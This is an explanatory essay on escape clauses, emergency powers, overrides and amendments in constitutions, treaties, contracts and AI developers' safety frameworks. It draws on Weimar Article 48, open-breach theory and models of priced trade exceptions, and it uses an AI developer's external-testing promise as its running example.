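# Escape clauses, emergency exceptions and overrides in binding commitments

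## What an exception clause is and how it is built

An exception clause lets a party depart from a commitment in stated circumstances without breaking it. Such clauses are common in long-term commitments. Constitutions give governments extra powers in an emergency, contracts excuse a supplier whose factory has flooded, and trade treaties let a country temporarily shelter an industry from imports. Some AI developers have put similar clauses into their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. An exception clause lets a commitment survive unforeseen events, but it can also let a party out of a promise that is merely expensive to keep.

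Suppose an AI developer publicly promises not to release a new model until an outside laboratory has tested it for dangerous capabilities. A week before the tests, the laboratory might burn down. Criminals might begin breaking into hospital networks, and the new model might be the best tool anyone has for finding and closing the security holes. Or a rival might release an equally strong model without any outside test.

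The developer could argue for release in each case, but on different grounds. The fire makes the promise impossible to keep on schedule, but it doesn't make the model safer, and another laboratory could run the tests later. The attack gives the developer a reason to release the model that is as public-spirited as the promise itself. After the rival's release, the developer can still keep its word but would lose more by doing so, and it may add that holding back no longer protects anybody. A competitor exception is a clause that loosens a commitment because a rival has acted or has failed to take the same precautions. It is the most disputed kind of exception in AI safety policy.

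### Exception, override, exit and amendment

Suppose the promise includes the words "unless the national cyber authority certifies an attack that the model would help to stop". The certified attack is the trigger, the event or finding that must be present before anyone may use the exception. Invocation means declaring that the trigger is present and using the exception. The promise still stands after the attack, so the developer must send its next model to the laboratory.

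The usual name for such a provision in treaties and in economics is "escape clause". *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines it as any provision that lets a country suspend concessions it has negotiated without violating or abrogating the agreement. A commentator in Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013) objects to the word "escape" for devices that give only temporary relief. The objection is reasonable, because a country that uses one remains in the treaty.

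An override is a power to set a rule aside by a stated procedure, without any triggering event. The developer's policy might let the board release an untested model by a three-quarters vote, without having to point to a fire or an attack. The United States Congress has a similar power over presidential vetoes, which it can override for any reason by a two-thirds vote in each house.

Exit ends the commitment altogether. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes it as a state's unilateral withdrawal from a treaty, which terminates its obligations and membership. Most exit clauses require notice, typically six or twelve months, and the large majority let the state leave without giving a reason. In the running example, the developer would give six months' notice that it was ending its testing promise, and after that period it would have no obligation to test.

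Amendment changes the rule itself. Treaty parties normally do this together, and the procedure can bind a state that never agreed to the change. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, reports that this worries some analysts. A company that has made a promise on its own can amend it alone, unless it has given someone else a say. It could replace "an outside laboratory" with "our own staff" the night before release. A demanding exception clause then achieves little, because the company never has to invoke it.

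### How common such clauses are

Constitutional emergency powers let a government declare a state of emergency, suspend certain rights and take over functions that normally belong to parliament or the courts. France adopted the first modern ones in 1795. By 2013, 171 countries, or about 90 per cent, had them, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). Their *Introduction* (2024) to the same study reports that 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency at the beginning of May 2020.

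The widely cited figure that nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions is correct if a bare mention of emergencies counts. It comes from the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database whose coders answer "yes" for any reference to a state of siege, martial law or similar, even if the text gives no procedure for declaring one. Constitutional Design Group's *State of Emergency* (2011) gives a lower figure, 82 per cent, from the same database, but its sample is 640 constitutions dating back to 1789, many of them no longer in force. The same report found emergency provisions in only half of the constitutions of Western Europe, the United States and Canada in 2000.

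Horváth (2025), in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, provides a more independent check because he read the texts of 40 European constitutions himself. Only two, those of Monaco and of Bosnia and Herzegovina, do not mention emergencies. Another eleven contain only a short, vague reference. Denmark's, for example, lets the king issue provisional laws "in an emergency" when parliament cannot assemble, but does not define an emergency. The other 27, about two thirds, define at least one emergency regime. Austria's classification depends on the definition used. Horváth counts it among the countries with a brief mention, while Bjørnskov and Voigt treat it as having had no emergency constitution since it abolished its 1934 one.

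A government can have emergency powers even if its constitution has few or no provisions for them. The US Constitution grants few, mostly to Congress, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a count of 123 powers in ordinary statutes that a president can use after declaring a national emergency.

A force majeure clause (French for "superior force") excuses a party to a contract from performing while an event outside its control, such as a war, flood or fire, prevents performance. A rise in costs is usually not enough, though parties go to court over whether an event prevented performance or only made it harder.

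Escape clauses are rarer in treaties than the attention they get suggests. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 19 per cent of the agreements in its sample have an escape clause and 70 per cent have a withdrawal clause. Only about 6 per cent have neither kind of clause and no limit on their duration. In an earlier random sample of 142 treaties, cited by Helfer, 60 per cent had an exit clause. Escape clauses are concentrated in trade, where most agreements have one. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the SALT arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had none.

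### Six questions that every clause answers

Bjørnskov and Voigt argue that an emergency constitution must deal, at least implicitly, with six matters: the conditions for an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who monitors the legality of what the government does, who exercises the powers, and what those powers are. Their list suits constitutions. It has no entry for a price, a cost fixed in advance that a party must bear when it invokes an exception, and in trade treaties the price is half the design. A list that also fits contracts, treaties and company promises looks like this:

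1. What triggers the exception?
2. Who decides that the trigger is present?
3. What does the exception permit?
4. How long does it last?
5. What does it cost the user?
6. Who reviews its use afterwards?

A drafter who leaves one of these out has still answered it, usually in favour of whoever invokes the clause.

Some triggers are strict, and others require almost nothing. Article 16 of the French constitution requires both a serious and immediate threat to the nation or its institutions and an interruption in the proper functioning of the constitutional authorities. Fiji's constitution of 1990 required only that the president "is satisfied that a grave emergency exists" which threatens the country's security or economic life. Strictly read, the trigger was the president's belief that such an emergency existed. Constitutions also name more kinds of trigger than they used to. The average constitution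 named about one of six broad categories (war, internal security, disaster, general danger, economic emergency, threats to the constitutional system) in 1950 and about 1.7 in 2011, going by Bjørnskov and Voigt's totals. For the AI developer, an outsider could confirm "a fire or flood that closes the laboratory", but "circumstances that make testing impractical" is loose enough to include a busy quarter.

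Even when a trigger is precisely defined, someone has to decide whether it has occurred. The share of emergency constitutions that gave the head of state the right to declare an emergency rose from 59 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2017. Over the same period, the share requiring another body to approve the declaration rose from 44 to 56 per cent. This is not always outside approval, meaning consent from a body that the invoking party does not control, because in some countries the approving body is the cabinet. South Africa allows a declaration only under an act of parliament. By contrast, the treaty provisions that Helfer's typology lists as self-judging exclusions let the state that wants relief decide for itself whether it qualifies. The developer's promise could give the decision to its chief executive, its board or the national cyber authority, and the same sentence about an attack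 would work quite differently in each case.

What an exception permits matters as much as who invokes it. Emergency powers often include warrantless searches and government by decree. In some countries they also include forced loans or, as International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions* notes, the postponement of elections. Mexico's constitution is narrower and lets the president suspend only the guarantees that hinder the response to the emergency. The suspension may not target a single individual. The developer could likewise write an exception that lets only hospital security teams use the untested model. If the attack turned out to be a false alarm, most of the promise's protection would have remained in place.

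The oldest control on an exception is a time limit. In the Roman Republic, emergency rule expired after six months. The modern equivalent is a sunset, a date on which an exception lapses unless someone renews it. Under Afghanistan's 2004 constitution, for example, an emergency could continue beyond two months only with the agreement of the National Assembly. In the surveys that Bjørnskov and Voigt report, the share of constitutions with a set period and legislative consent for extensions rose from 19 per cent in 1979 to 36 per cent in 2017. For AI, the value of a sunset depends on how the model is released. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off when the exception lapses, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, others have copies that it cannot switch off.

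Constitutions seldom require a government to give something up in return for declaring an emergency, but trade law does attach such a condition to escape clauses. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, a country that used the escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. This gave governments a reason to use antidumping law instead, since a complaint that foreign firms are trading unfairly can bring similar protection without the compensation. Rosendorff and Milner cite economists who call antidumping "a poor man's" escape clause. A developer would likewise have a reason to amend its policy instead of invoking an exception if each exception delayed its next model by, say, three months and amendments carried no penalty.

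Review comes last and is the hardest to assess. Legislatures can investigate and courts can rule, but the courts' record is mixed. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) the United States Supreme Court held the military trial of a civilian unlawful, but in *Korematsu* (1944) it upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Bjørnskov and Voigt know of no dataset showing whether monitoring has become stronger or weaker over time. A reviewer also needs proof that the trigger was present, meaning evidence that someone other than the invoking party must accept. If the developer kept no record of what it knew about the attack on the day it released the model, the reviewer has only the developer's account.

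### The informed party is the interested party

The developer is best placed to judge how much its model would help the hospitals and how dangerous the model might be without tests, but it also earns money from every week of earlier release. This is the basic tension in all exception clauses, because the party that knows most about whether the emergency is real is usually the one that gains from declaring it. Pelc, in *Making and bending international rules*, asks how treaties can allow the flexibility that governments need while preventing its abuse.

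Justice Robert Jackson described the same problem in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. He wrote that the framers of the American constitution had left out emergency powers because they suspected that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". The Cato Institute's main modern example is the border wall. Congress had refused President Trump the $5.6 billion he wanted, so in February 2019 he declared an emergency to fund the wall under a military construction statute. Earlier presidents had used that statute only around the Gulf War and after the attacks of September 11. "I didn't need to do this," Trump said, "but I'd rather do it much faster." Majorities in both houses voted to end the emergency but fell short of the two thirds needed to override his veto. Cato argues for tighter limits on presidents, so its choice of cases is not neutral,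 but Trump's own remark supports its use of this one.

An emergency can also be real and still serve as a pretext. Shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, a hurricane struck the country. He used it to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and his rule lasted for decades. Misuse therefore includes both invoking an exception when the circumstances it was written for are absent and going beyond what those circumstances require. A carefully written trigger guards against the first kind of misuse, but it would not have stopped Trujillo, because the hurricane would have met any definition of a disaster.

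Having an outsider decide does not resolve the tension. The national cyber authority has no revenue at stake in the model's release, but it knows less about the model than the developer, and may learn most of what it knows from the developer. It also takes time to decide, and the hospitals lack time during an attack. Formal models of escape clauses mostly address this with a penalty for use, so that a party invokes the clause only when its need outweighs the penalty.

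### Two errors

Any exception clause will sometimes give the wrong result. It can refuse a justified exception, as when the attack on the hospitals is real and the model would help, but the model goes unused because the drafters thought only of fires. It can also allow an unjustified one, as when the developer presents an ordinary run of break-ins as a national attack and releases a model with a dangerous capability that the laboratory would have found.

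According to Helfer, treaty flexibility provisions that are too easy to invoke encourage self-serving use and cause cooperation to break down. Even before anyone invokes them, a state that expects its partners to escape their obligations has less reason to invest in complying. Provisions that are too onerous to invoke discourage self-serving use, but they may prevent the parties from reaching agreement or lead to widespread violations if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

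Stricter wording, such as requiring certificates from two authorities instead of one, lets the developer get away with fewer false alarms but makes it wait longer, perhaps too long, in a real emergency. Only better evidence about whether the trigger is present reduces both errors. Without it, the drafter has to decide which error would be worse. If the laboratory is testing for help with biological weapons, a wrongful release could do irreversible harm, and a few weeks of weaker hospital defences may be the lesser evil. For a small upgrade to a model that has already passed, the delay could easily be worse.

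The two errors also differ in what the promisor can do about them. If a developer faces a real attack and the clause forbids release, it might release the model anyway. It would then be breaking its promise outside any procedure, with no limit on who gets the model and no review afterward.

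## The case against writing exceptions into a commitment

Some lawyers and economists would rather see a promisor occasionally break a rule without exceptions than give it written permission to depart from the rule, because they expect it to use the permission far more often than it would break its word. Others doubt that the wording matters once a real emergency arrives.

### The unconditional promise

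The economic argument begins with *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. They showed that a government's best plan when it makes an announcement can stop being its best plan when the time comes to act, even if nothing unforeseen has happened and its goals are the same. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees there. If people believe the announcement, nobody builds. But once houses are standing, the government does better by protecting them than by letting them flood. People who foresee this build anyway, and the government pays for levees it never wanted.

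A developer's promise to let an outside laboratory test an AI model before release has the same structure. Because of the promise, customers sign contracts and a regulator puts off writing a rule. By the week of release the developer has those benefits, and only the burden of waiting remains. An exception that the developer can invoke on its own judgement lets it reconsider the promise at the very moment the promise was meant to bind it. Customers and the regulator can foresee this, so they may never trust a promise with a loose exception.

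Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow simple rules, so that everyone notices a departure, and that changing those rules should be slow and difficult except in emergencies. Their argument is against leaving the promisor free to choose, so it counts against an exception clause only to the extent that the clause gives the promisor that freedom. A clause that someone else triggers might not do so.

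Human rights law contains some promises with no exceptions. Article 2(2) of the Convention against Torture rules out every justification for torture, including war, the threat of war, political instability and any other public emergency. Article 15(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend most of its obligations in a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Under Article 15(2), no state may suspend the bans on torture and slavery, the rule against punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time, or the right to life, except for deaths that result from lawful acts of war.

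The drafters made only a short list of rights absolute, and most of these forbid the state to do something. A government can refrain from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment all at once, in any circumstances, so it never has to break one of these bans to keep another. But a duty to act, such as holding a trial within a month, may become impossible to perform if the courthouse floods.

*The Inevitability of Emergency Powers*, a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, defends the absolute ban on torture and the lack of presidential emergency powers in the US Constitution. It concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that torture may be morally justified in some versions of the ticking bomb case, in which a prisoner knows where a bomb is and will not tell, but it gives two reasons for keeping the ban absolute. First, if there really is a bomb, officials will probably do what they think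 necessary whatever the law is, so the ban works in practice as a very strong presumption. Second, if the law allowed torture in any circumstances, there would be too much of it, because officials would "start hearing bombs ticking everywhere". The second reason applies even when officials act in good faith, because an honest president is still prone to see an emergency where most observers see an ordinary policy choice.

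Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor who disagrees with the absolutists, also sees this danger. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) proposes a written regime of temporary detention powers for use after terrorist attacks, which the legislature could renew only by larger and larger majorities. Ackerman admits that such a regime may lead officials to use emergency powers more often. They now handle nearly all disturbing events under ordinary criminal law, but with the new powers available they might start to call middling crises emergencies.

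Tribe and Gudridge (2004) argue in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that Ackerman's emergency regime is worth having only if it permits things that the ordinary constitution condemns, since otherwise it adds nothing. They would respond to terrorism with ordinary constitutional law, and they cite the Supreme Court's statement in *Ex parte Milligan* that the constitution is a law "equally in war and in peace". Their position is less rigid than that quotation suggests, because they also mention that the crucial terms in the Fourth Amendment are flexible. Flexible terms can act as exceptions even when a rule has none written into it. The amendment bans "unreasonable" searches and seizures, and a search that is unreasonable in a quiet week may be reasonable during an attack.

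For the argument to succeed, misuse of an exception clause must do more harm than keeping the promise in emergencies would. Suppose that a promisor makes 100 decisions under a commitment. Two of them fall in real emergencies, when keeping the promise does 10 units of harm each time. In the other 98, keeping it does no significant harm. A strict rule therefore does 2 × 10 = 20 units of harm. An exception clause prevents this harm, but the promisor also misuses it 15 times, doing 2 units of harm each time. The flexible rule therefore does 15 × 2 = 30 units of harm, 10 more than the strict rule.

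With *e* emergencies that each cause a loss of *L* and *m* misuses that each cause a loss of *c*, the two rules break even when *m* × *c* = *e* × *L*. Here they break even at 10 misuses in the 98 ordinary decisions, a rate of about 10 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent in the example.

The clause breaks even when misuse makes up *L* / (*L* + *c*) of all invocations, which here is 10/12, or 83 per cent. So it would still be worth having if four out of every five invocations were misuse. To show that an exception does more harm than good, a critic must show that each misuse is harmful compared with each emergency, as well as that parties mostly invoke it without good cause.

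The first of Dorf on Law's two reasons also changes the calculation. If officials break the strict rule in one of the two emergencies, and the breach itself does no damage, the strict rule causes a loss of only 10, and the clause stops being worthwhile after five misuses.

The best reply to these arguments is that the example treats every emergency as equally severe. If one of the two emergencies causes a loss of 1,000, the total loss is 1,010 under the strict rule and still 30 under the flexible one. Even if the promisor misused the exception in all 98 ordinary decisions, the loss would be 196, still much smaller than under the strict rule. An unlikely catastrophe can also change the comparison. Adding a one-in-a-hundred chance of an emergency that causes a loss of 1,000 to the original example raises the strict rule's expected loss by 10, which makes the two rules equal.

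Dorf on Law describes a catastrophe of this kind. A missile or meteor hits Congress while it is in session and leaves too few members alive to act. To restore order, the president would have to detain people without access to a court and give orders to unwilling state officials, but the constitution forbids both. If he did nothing in order to obey those two rules, he would let the constitutional order collapse. Abraham Lincoln made the same argument in 1861, after suspending *habeas corpus*, the right to have a court review one's detention. He asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted "lest that one be violated".

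But misuse can also end in catastrophe. If each of the 15 misuses carries a one-in-1,500 chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, the flexible rule's expected loss also rises by 10, and the strict rule is better again. With stakes this high, the routine cases hardly affect the choice. It depends on two small probabilities that nobody knows well: the chance that a strict rule will forbid something essential, and the chance that a flexible one will permit something disastrous. With a ban on torture, the danger of an exception is easy to see, while it takes an elaborate story to make torture essential. With a promise to withhold a defensive tool, even during an attack on hospitals, the comparison is much closer.

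People who profess absolute rules may not keep them. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, reports the charge that such a position is either naive or hypocritical, and Ackerman predicts that serious politicians will ignore it after an attack, to popular applause. Justice Hugo Black is the usual example. According to Reason's *What the Japanese Internment Case Teaches About Judicial Deference to Presidential Power* (2025), he wanted courts to protect free speech "without any deviation, without exception", yet he wrote the opinion in *Korematsu*, the Japanese American exclusion case, and shortly before his death still maintained that the Court had been right. Black's absolutism concerned speech and *Korematsu* was not a speech case, so the example shows only that a judge famous for refusing exceptions in one area could accept a very large one in another.

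### Open breach

One response to governments that do whatever they think an emergency requires is to let them act but refuse to call their actions lawful. Gross calls this the extra-legal measures model. He assumes that emergencies call for extraordinary responses, that constitutional arguments have seldom stopped governments from making them, and that emergency measures tend to become part of ordinary law afterwards. On his account, that process starts when the exception is written into the law. In *Emergency's Challenges* (2020) he again lists the normalisation of the exception among his main concerns. A US Senate committee found in 1974 that the country had been in a nearly continuous state of emergency since 1933, with almost 470 pieces of emergency legislation still in force.

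So the law should keep its categorical rule. An official who believes that disaster is otherwise unavoidable may break the rule, but must say openly that she has broken it and why. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to accept what she did. If it rejects the act, she may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial. It may instead ratify the act, for instance by passing a law that grants her immunity. She has to act without knowing what the public will decide, and Gross relies on this uncertainty to discourage breaches that are merely convenient.

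His best historical case is *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During hostilities with France, Congress authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams's order to the navy also covered ships coming from them. Following that order, Captain George Little helped capture the *Flying Fish*, a Danish vessel on its way from a French port, and its owners sued. Chief Justice Marshall admitted that he had first been inclined to excuse Little, but the Court ruled unanimously that a president's order could not make the seizure lawful, and Little had to pay. Congress reimbursed him from the Treasury in 1807. The rule survived, and Little, who had broken it in good faith, did not bear the cost. In 1815 a court in New Orleans fined Andrew Jackson $1,000 for defying it and jailing a judge, and Congress took 29 years to pay the money back.

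Tushnet (2003), in *Defending Korematsu?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He considers three options: interpreting the ordinary constitution to deal with emergencies, writing limits on emergency powers into it, and treating those powers as outside it. He argues that the first fails because judges under pressure will read permission into almost any text. For example, the US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, and its drafters had in mind laws that excused debtors from paying in hard times. The Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Blaisdell*, during the Depression.

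Written limits also fail because each broad reading makes a broader one easier to justify. The US Constitution allows the suspension of *habeas corpus* in cases of "Rebellion or Invasion". Tushnet asks whether the attack on the World Trade Center was an invasion. If it was close enough to count, the threat of another attack may count too, and then perhaps a threat from Iraq. Each step also sets a precedent. A later court can reason that if a measure was lawful when the danger turned out to be slight, it must be lawful now that the danger is serious. Justice Jackson warned of this in his *Korematsu* dissent, writing that a principle approved by the courts "lies about like a loaded weapon".

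Tushnet wants officials who step outside the constitution to regret it, return to the rules as soon as they can, and compensate the people they harmed. Congress did compensate the interned Japanese Americans, but not until 1988, more than forty years later. He concedes that his proposal leaves no legal check on what officials do in the meantime.

Under open breach, the AI developer's testing promise would contain no exceptions. If the hospitals came under attack, the developer would release the untested model and announce that it had broken its word. Suppose that an unforgiven breach costs it 10 in fines and lost business, and that the public forgives nine breaches in ten when the attack is real and two in ten when it is not. The expected penalty is then 1 for a real attack and 8 otherwise. If early release is worth 5, the developer breaks its promise only in a real emergency, even though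 nobody has written a definition of one.

The scheme works because the public can tell a real emergency from a false alarm. If a frightened public forgives eight in ten breaches in both cases, the expected penalty is only 2, and the developer will also release on a false alarm.

Ackerman makes this objection about governments. The model is meant for the aftermath of a terrorist strike, when there is mass panic. An official who has made a virtue of lawlessness then has every reason to stir up more panic. Lawlessness may escalate, and the public may never calmly judge the official. Ackerman writes that Gross and Tushnet offer a choice between oppression that the law has made normal and "a lawless police state". He would rather have the legislature review and reauthorise extraordinary powers while they are in use than approve them afterwards.

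Gross anticipates the objection that his model leads towards authoritarian rule. He answers that the need for ratification slows officials down, and that repeatedly bending the law damages it more than an occasional acknowledged breach. The record only partly supports him. Captain Little faced an independent court and a Congress under no threat, and his offence was seizing one ship. He could be judged afterwards because those institutions were still in place. An official who breaks the rule by closing the court or postponing the election stops the people who were supposed to judge her from doing so.

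A more ordinary difficulty is getting anyone to admit a violation. President Jefferson held that an officer who broke the law for the public good should admit it and let the country judge him, but Gross notes that it was in a private letter that Jefferson acknowledged one such act of his own. Since Lincoln, presidents have almost always claimed that the Constitution gave them the powers they used. An official who has a legal argument, however weak, risks less by making it than by admitting a violation. A company would be in the same position, and its lawyers would advise it to say that it had complied.

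Forgiveness can also become routine, which removes the uncertainty the model depends on. Americans can sue federal officials personally for violating their constitutional rights, but Gross reports that the government has become practically certain to pay the damages. He maintains that the logic of personal liability still holds, though the deterrent is much weaker. Even after an official's own country has forgiven her, foreign courts may still try her for torture.

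### The claim that no clause binds in a real emergency

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later defended the Nazi regime, thought arguments about drafting missed the point. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that legal rules presuppose a normal situation, and that a true emergency is by definition one the rule-makers did not foresee. No text can therefore specify when an emergency exists or what it will require, so somebody has to decide, and in Schmitt's view whoever does so holds the real power in the state.

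Tushnet explains that Schmitt first distinguished unlimited emergency rule from a kind that law could confine by naming the occasions, the criteria and the permitted actions. Schmitt gave up the distinction a year later because he thought a nation fighting for its existence will not let law restrain it. Tushnet accepts much of this practical point without adopting Schmitt's politics. He thinks a written clause can give officials "a fig-leaf of legal justification" for using sheer power.

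Schmitt's conclusion does not follow from his premise. Nobody can list all future emergencies, but a clause can still state who decides, whose consent they need and when their powers end. South Africa's requirement of an act of parliament, for instance, does not depend on foreseeing any particular crisis. Schmitt therefore has to rely on his other claim, that people in power will ignore such limits when survival is at stake. That is a claim about behaviour, and whether it is true can vary from country to country.

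The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend a version that is easier to test. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011) they argue that legislatures and courts are too slow and too poorly informed to control a modern president in a crisis, so legal limits do little to restrain him. Schmitt saw mainly a decision, but Posner and Vermeule argue that politics still restrains the president, who has to win elections, keep his party together and persuade the public that he is telling the truth. Because a president can get less done when people distrust him, he has a reason to accept some limits voluntarily, for example by appointing members of the other party or letting an independent commission see his evidence.

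Posner and Vermeule's theory fits a company's promise even better than a constitution, because there is often no court to enforce the promise. If a developer misuses an exception, the people who can punish it are mostly its customers, employees and investors, along with any government that is watching. The wording still matters, since they cannot punish a breach that they cannot recognise. The theory is therefore a good reason not to expect a clause to enforce itself, but a much weaker reason to leave the clause out.

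### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Germany's first republic (1919–1933) is the standard evidence that emergency clauses are dangerous. Under Article 48 of its constitution, which Tushnet quotes in translation, the president could take "the necessary measures" in response to a serious disturbance of public safety and order, or the danger of one. He could temporarily suspend the rights to personal liberty, free expression and property, among others. He had to inform the parliament (the Reichstag) immediately and revoke any measure it voted against.

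Article 48 of the Weimar constitution set loose conditions for its use and let the president decide whether they were met. It included no time limit and no penalty for invoking it. The only real check on the president was a Reichstag vote, and Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag.

Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 often between 1919 and 1924, against armed uprisings and then during the hyperinflation. Parliamentary government resumed afterwards. A second period of frequent use began in July 1930, when the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's plan to cover the budget deficit and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by emergency decree. The Reichstag had the power to revoke the decree and voted to do so. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and issued a revised decree. In the September election the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107. From then on the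 Social Democrats declined to vote the decrees down because they feared another election and a worse government.

Historians commonly give the following counts, though some totals differ by a few decrees.

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 |

Within two years the exception in Article 48 had become the ordinary way of making law, covering taxes, wages and public spending. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used it to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state, and Schmitt defended the move in court. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag building burned, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended the main civil liberties. It stayed in force until 1945. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, passed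 separately by a two-thirds vote, after the police had arrested many of the Communist deputies.

Schmitt can claim some support from this. The president decided what counted as an emergency, and when the Reichstag disagreed, he dissolved it. But the constitution gave him the power to do so. Hindenburg revoked the first decree when the Reichstag demanded it, as Article 48 required, and then got round the demand by dissolving the Reichstag under Article 25. If the drafters had barred dissolution while an emergency measure was in force, or made each decree lapse after a month unless the Reichstag voted for it, he would have had to choose between giving way and openly breaking the constitution. Nobody can know which he would have chosen. The episode does not show that law could not have bound him, because the constitution left him free to dissolve the Reichstag after it rejected a decree.

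Later drafters blamed the clause, and Ackerman describes the present German constitution as a reaction to Weimar. He says that even in the gravest emergency it allows only narrow restrictions on basic rights, such as detention for up to four days without a judge, and that it protects the work of the constitutional court. Scholars of Latin America whom Tushnet cites also say poor design is a major cause of the abuse of emergency powers there. Tushnet doubts that better design would help, because American judges have tended to stretch the constitution to fit the emergency and he sees little reason to expect them to do better under a new text.

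Events after September 1930 fit Posner and Vermeule's account better than Schmitt's. The Reichstag could still legally revoke any decree, but its majority usually chose not to. Tighter drafting would have helped in July 1930, but it would have helped less in 1932, when the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats and no majority wanted to defend the republic. Ackerman (2004) concedes in *This Is Not a War* that no constitutional design, including his own, can guarantee against the very worst cases.

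The claim that no clause binds has clear counterexamples. President Truman believed that a steel strike would endanger American troops in Korea, but he still returned the mills he had seized when the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1952. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law but obliges him to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demands this. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the Assembly. Within three hours, 190 of the 300 members had got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and all of them voted to end it. Yoon complied before dawn. The members and the crowd outside showed courage, but the clause also mattered because it let everyone, including the soldiers, know in advance exactly which vote would settle the matter.

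## The case for a written exception that must be paid for or proved

Most economists and political scientists who model treaties favor a commitment with a conditional exception over either a strict rule or a loose one. In their models, a party that uses the exception must either accept a penalty or show somebody else that it has a good reason. A penalty discourages a party that doesn't need the exception much, and nobody has to examine its reasons. Requiring proof lets a party with a good reason use the exception without a penalty, but somebody has to check the claim and pay for the checking.

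### An exception with a price

Rosendorff and Milner model two governments that have agreed to keep their trade barriers low. Each cares about its consumers, who gain from low barriers, and about its firms, which gain from high barriers at home and low ones abroad. Both governments do better when they both keep barriers low than when they both raise them, but each does best by raising its own barriers while the other keeps its barriers low. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the governments play it again every year.

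In the standard solution, each government cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. This threat works as long as a government gains less by cheating than it loses when cooperation ends. But the gain from cheating changes from year to year, because a fall in world prices or a change of political alliances can suddenly make firms' demands for protection much harder to resist. Neither government knows how much pressure it will face in later years, or how much the other is facing now. Under a strict agreement, if the pressure in any year is high enough to make one government cheat, cooperation ends permanently.

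Rosendorff and Milner's model therefore gives each government a third option, which is to raise its barriers for a year and openly pay a price, *k*. The other government does not retaliate, because it may want the same option later. Both go back to low barriers the next year.

Suppose that raising barriers gains a government 2 units in an ordinary year, 6 in a bad year and 20 in a terrible one, and that future cooperation is worth 10 to it. (In the model this value depends partly on the price, but the example holds it fixed.) Without an exception, the government keeps the agreement in ordinary and bad years, because 2 and 6 are less than 10. In a terrible year it breaks the agreement, and cooperation ends.

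If the exception costs 1, the government uses it every year, since it gains 2 even in an ordinary year, and the agreement stays in force but achieves nothing. If the exception costs 8, the government keeps its word in ordinary and bad years and pays only in terrible ones. If it costs 15, the government never pays, because in a terrible year it would rather leave the agreement and lose 10, so an exception this expensive has the same effect as no exception.

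Rosendorff and Milner call this limit, 10 in the example, *K*. At that price, a government is indifferent between paying and leaving for good. Any price up to *K* keeps the agreement alive, and governments use the exception more often when the price is lower. Two identical governments would agree on the price that makes the agreement most valuable to them, or on *K* if that price is higher than *K*. In the model, some agreement with a priced exception is at least as good for both governments as an agreement without one.

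A government accepts the penalty for using the exception without an outside power forcing it to, because doing so keeps the future benefits of cooperation. An international organisation only has to tell the other governments whether it has complied. In the model, the injured country receives nothing from the penalty, so the penalty need not be compensation. A developer that released an AI model before an outside laboratory had tested it could delay its next one for three months as a penalty, as long as everyone could see the delay.

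*K* falls when a party cares less about the future, which weakens the scheme. A developer that expects to run out of money within a year would rather break its promise than pay much for an exception. The exception would therefore need a low price, even though a low price invites frequent use and this developer may have the strongest reason to misuse it.

Rosendorff and Milner find both kinds of failure in monetary agreements. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue its currency in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term whose meaning even economists could not agree on, and countries often devalued. Devaluations became less and less acceptable under the later European Exchange Rate Mechanism, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. These cases fit the model only loosely, because the two systems differed in how clearly they defined the conditions for devaluing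 as well as in what a country gave up by doing so.

A penalty can also limit the use of an override, without the need to define a trigger. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. The penalty keeps the government out of ordinary decisions. After a very large shock, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled, so the government never incurs the penalty. An override may therefore influence decisions even if nobody uses it.

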